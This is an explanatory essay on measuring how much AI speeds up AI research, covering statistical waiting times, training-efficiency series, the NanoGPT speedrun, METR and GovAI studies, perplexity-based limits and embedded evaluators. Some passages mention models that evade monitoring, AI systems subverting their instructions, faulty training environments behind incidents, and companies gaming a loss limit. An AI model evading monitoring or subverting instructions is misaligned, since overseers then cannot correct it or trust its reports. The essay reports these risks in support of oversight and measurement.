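A company can reduce measurement error by repeating its tests, but measuring more often won't reduce the variation in research output that comes from luck, because good ideas arrive irregularly.

Suppose progress consists of separate improvements of equal size that arrive at random. The company counts them without error and knows how many used to arrive each month. Then the rate doubles. The standard error of a count like this is roughly its square root, so under the same two-standard-error test as before, the company can rule out a slower pace after:

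months = 8 / (old monthly number × (2 − slower pace)²)

| Improvements a month before the doubling | To rule out no change | To rule out 1.5x | To rule out 1.8x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 32 months | 200 months |
| 3.5 | 2 months | 9 months | 57 months |
| 10 | Under 1 month | 3 months | 20 months |
| 50 | Under 1 month | Under 1 month | 4 months |

In the first row, improvements of 10% each would make training about three times as efficient in a year, which is a realistic pace for algorithms. The company would still need more than two and a half years to rule out 1.5x, and checking every day wouldn't shorten that. The earlier worked example left out this kind of luck, so waits based on capability scores may also be longer than in that example.

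Continuous measurement works best when research advances in many small steps, as Anthropic argues its own research does. If a few big ideas account for most of the progress, the company has to wait for more of them before it can tell whether research has sped up.

### Training efficiency

The most relevant series would measure training efficiency. Each month, the company would train a small model from scratch with its latest methods and the same amount of computing power, then record how good the model is. It could also fix the score and record how much computing power it needs to reach it. Either way, a larger training run couldn't explain an improvement, which rules out one of the main alternatives to AI as the cause. The improvement could still come from more staff or more chips for experiments.

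Outsiders can only approximate this. Epoch AI statistically estimates how much of the gain in capability scores came from better software, using estimates of the computing power behind each model. This method requires finished models and computing power figures that companies often withhold. Machine Heart's *Anthropic Publishes a Rare Loss Curve, Revealing Three Powerful Internal Models* (2026, in Chinese) reports a partial exception. In December Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer. This suggests that Anthropic owes much of its progress to efficiency, but an upper limit on each model's computing power is too imprecise to show how quickly efficiency is improving.

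The main weakness of testing on a small model is that the results may not carry over to large ones. Some tricks help only small models, and the tests can miss some of the most valuable advances, which help only at scale. A company can check a sample of improvements on larger models, but that is slow and expensive.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that is like a small version of this series. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips of a fixed type. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

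In an April 2026 *Note*, METR classified the human and agent contributions. Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four were real improvements, but METR rated none as deep. One agent noticed that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since many recent human contributions were of a similar kind. The contest also doesn't record failed attempts, the cost of running the agents, or how closely people directed them. The contributions that METR rated shallow or moderate made training about 21 times faster, and the deeper ones added a further factor of only about 1.5, so AI could speed up this sort of research considerably without having deep ideas.

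The 77 records arrived at an average of 3.5 a month, the rate in the second row of the table above. If the pace doubled, it would take about nine months to rule out a speedup of only 1.5x, even if every record were the same size. So tracking a busy public contest with a precise score would distinguish the two speedups hardly any sooner than tracking Anthropic's model releases.

Agents have improved quickly at a related contest that counts training steps instead of minutes and mainly allows changes to the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model as it learns. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 attempts over two weeks. Opus 4.7 got the number of steps down to 2,930, beating the human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect's later test, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covered 153 autonomous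 runs by 18 models. By then the human record was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and that record, while Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39%.

The record labelled "human" fell by 390 steps between the two tests. Outside observers cannot tell how much of that improvement came from people's use of AI tools, even though every contributor to the contest is named.

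### Discoveries in the public record

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a study for METR, uses public records of discoveries to look for a change in the pace of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers warn that mistakes probably remain.

Cybersecurity showed by far the clearest acceleration. The table counts the security flaws disclosed in four widely used products or product groups. The fourth column is the 2026 count, extrapolated to a full year, divided by the 2025 total.

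| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8x | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11x | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8x | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5x | 1.3% |

The last column shows that such labels are weak evidence of the cause. Microsoft credited AI with finding almost none of its individual flaws, yet told customers to expect more of them because AI was helping defenders. Companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for flaws, so part of the increase may come from extra effort that would have found more flaws even with older tools.

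Many of the extra flaws were serious. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. But while the number of flaws disclosed rose 45% in the first half of 2026, the number that attackers were known to exploit rose only 10%. Attackers may not have started using the new ones yet.

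Cunningham and Rush found that mathematics research had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but papers vary enormously in value. Counting solutions to famous problems avoids this difficulty, but there are very few to count. People had solved just under two problems a year from a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green. AI helped solve three problems from such lists in 2026, which Cunningham and Rush consider weak evidence of a faster pace. Solutions to the much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős also rose in 2026, but an earlier rise in 2024 remains unexplained.

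The study found no clear acceleration in the seven series it tracked for algorithms, the area closest to AI research. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware, as it had since 2013. Gurobi, a commercial solver for planning problems, became 13% faster in 2024 and 0.6% faster in 2025. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before. NanoGPT records had come more regularly since September 2025, after a slow stretch, but Cunningham and Rush couldn't tell whether that was an acceleration.

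Measures of research output can stay flat even while companies announce many gains from AI, because each gain may be small. Google DeepMind, for instance, used its AlphaEvolve system to cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. If training efficiency triples each year, 1% is about three days' progress. A company could announce a gain like that every month without speeding up noticeably.

Secrecy could also explain why the public series is flat. The study dates from August 2026, when Anthropic privately estimated its own acceleration at just under 2x. Anthropic doesn't publish its best algorithms, and it had limited how much its public models could help others develop frontier AI. The flat series therefore doesn't rule out acceleration inside a company. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence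 from inside the companies.

### Counting the wrong thing

Internal counts also have problems, because the result can depend on what is counted. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If a threshold were set at double the earlier rate, the same developers would be well past it in coding activity, at up to 2.8 times that rate, but well short of it in releases, at 1.3 times.

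Much of the extra code evidently never reached a release. It may have been unnecessary, or still waiting for someone to review, test or combine it with other work. AI research also has stages between starting work and using the result. A company could count experiments started, experiments finished, improvements that worked on a small model, or improvements that went into the next large one. Counts from the early stages are available sooner, but AI can inflate them without speeding up anything that matters.

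The number of adopted improvements, weighted by the computing power each saves, is probably the best compromise. It leaves out failed ideas and busywork, and it doesn't depend on release dates. The company would have to measure each saving under the same conditions, because two improvements that each save 10% may save much less than 20% together.

### Models between releases

A company can also test its internal models as it finishes them, whether or not it plans to release them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the results of such tests on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). His charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Machine Heart notes that the November model scored significantly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Outsiders saw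 that score within weeks, without waiting for a release.

These scores are as noisy as those of released models, and models built around the same time share methods and errors. Testing a single model every week during its training would add even less information. Its scores rise as training goes on, whatever the pace of research, so the company would have to compare it with older models at the same stage of training.

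### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that every company could take on every model. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The formula is:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If p is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4, which is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely options. Better predictions lower the perplexity towards 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this example is ln 4, or about 1.39.

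Companies measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before any reinforcement learning. Loss is therefore available early, and Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

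Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures on 22 November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These must be losses, since perplexity can't be lower than 1. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He didn't name a first limit. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

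A limit like this would be a capability threshold, but plotting the same figures over time could also reveal a change of pace.

A single company's loss would have been a poor measure of AI acceleration in the past. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Anyone watching only that loss would have missed the industry-wide acceleration of 2024. The loss then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Dividing that pace by the earlier, near-zero pace gives an enormous ratio that has little to do with how much faster AI as a whole was improving.

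In reply, Kaplan makes the same criticism using Anthropic's own capability scores. Phoenix Tech's *OpenAI Proposes a "Speed Limit" for AI, Anthropic Responds* (2026), also in Chinese, gives the figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

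Kaplan also thinks a limit would be easy to game, because a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might find it harder to judge a new training objective or a new way of dividing text into pieces, either of which can change the score for reasons unrelated to ability.

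Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the gains that loss doesn't measure. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a wider standard, and think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for the comparison. They worry more about unused progress. Under a limit, researchers would keep finding better methods without training a model that used them, and a company that later dropped the limit could advance very quickly. Until then, every measure based on finished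 models would show slow progress, but a record of training efficiency would show that unused methods were accumulating.

A company has little reason to game a loss curve that it uses only to follow its own research, but much more reason if a bad reading would halt training. Kaplan would track loss alongside how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Gaming all of these measures together would be harder. But acceleration thresholds concern the last of them, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

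### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons not to publish all this. Pachocki concedes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A rival that saw OpenAI's loss fall steeply after years of little change would also learn that large gains from pretraining were still possible, and could move people and chips to look for them. More detailed measurements, such as which changes saved the most computing power, would help rivals even more. Publishing them could therefore speed up other companies and contribute to the acceleration that the measurements are meant to warn of.

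A company can limit what rivals learn by setting its training efficiency in some past month to 100 and publishing only the later values on that scale, which would show whether progress had sped up without revealing how. Rivals would still learn that something was working. But OpenAI and Anthropic each evidently decided that they could accept some disclosure, since they released their loss curves within two weeks of each other, although companies had long treated such data as among their most sensitive.

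Another compromise is to delay publication. If a company publishes its figures six months late, they are less useful to competitors, but the public loses most of the benefit of measuring continuously. Outside evaluators could see the figures immediately under a duty of confidentiality.

### Evaluators who stay

METR needed 11 weeks to learn how Anthropic measured its research, gather the data and assess them. A team that stayed inside could do most of that once and then update its estimate every month. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. They would track the share of research that AI leads, as well as two other measures the company has begun to publish, on how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The computing data could help evaluators judge whether AI caused any speed-up,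 because a sudden shift of chips towards experiments could also make progress faster.

Continuous measurement would require few people. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, so permanent teams of that size at five companies would need 12 or 13 people. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than salaries, because anyone able to judge this work could also get a job doing it.

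A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it when the findings become inconvenient. Redactions such as those in METR's assessment would also remain a problem unless evaluators had the right to publish a minimum, such as their estimate of the pace and its uncertainty. A law could guarantee both continued access and the right to publish. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles that Dario Amodei has proposed for legislation, including embedded evaluators with access like an employee's and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

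### What governments could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that existing data, mostly benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. It proposes metrics that companies and independent groups could start tracking with government support. These include how researchers divide their time and the capital share of research spending, which is the part that goes on things like computing power instead of people. If a company used to spend $70 on computing for every $30 on staff and now spends $90 for every $10, its capital share has risen from 70% to 90%.

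Companies already record their spending, and auditors know how to check it. A rising capital share of that spending could mean that AI is replacing researchers' labour, but it could also mean that the company has bought more chips or that chip prices have risen. The paper also proposes tracking incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions, because research may outpace people's ability to oversee it.

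Measurements like these would be essential to a policy outlined by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Its August 2026 report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and talent elsewhere, for instance into spreading the use of existing AI. Because the thresholds concern particular research activities, the government could apply them without knowing the overall pace of progress, but it would still need to see what happens inside the companies.

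No law gives the US government such access. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and setting up evaluations. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards continuous measurement, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

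A legal limit on research speed would face the same difficulties as a company's acceleration threshold, and lawyers on both sides would dispute the baseline, the index and the breakpoint. Most of the draft law's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. To measure how much research had sped up by then, evaluators would need records from before the change, so companies would have to start keeping comparable monthly records well before any law required them.
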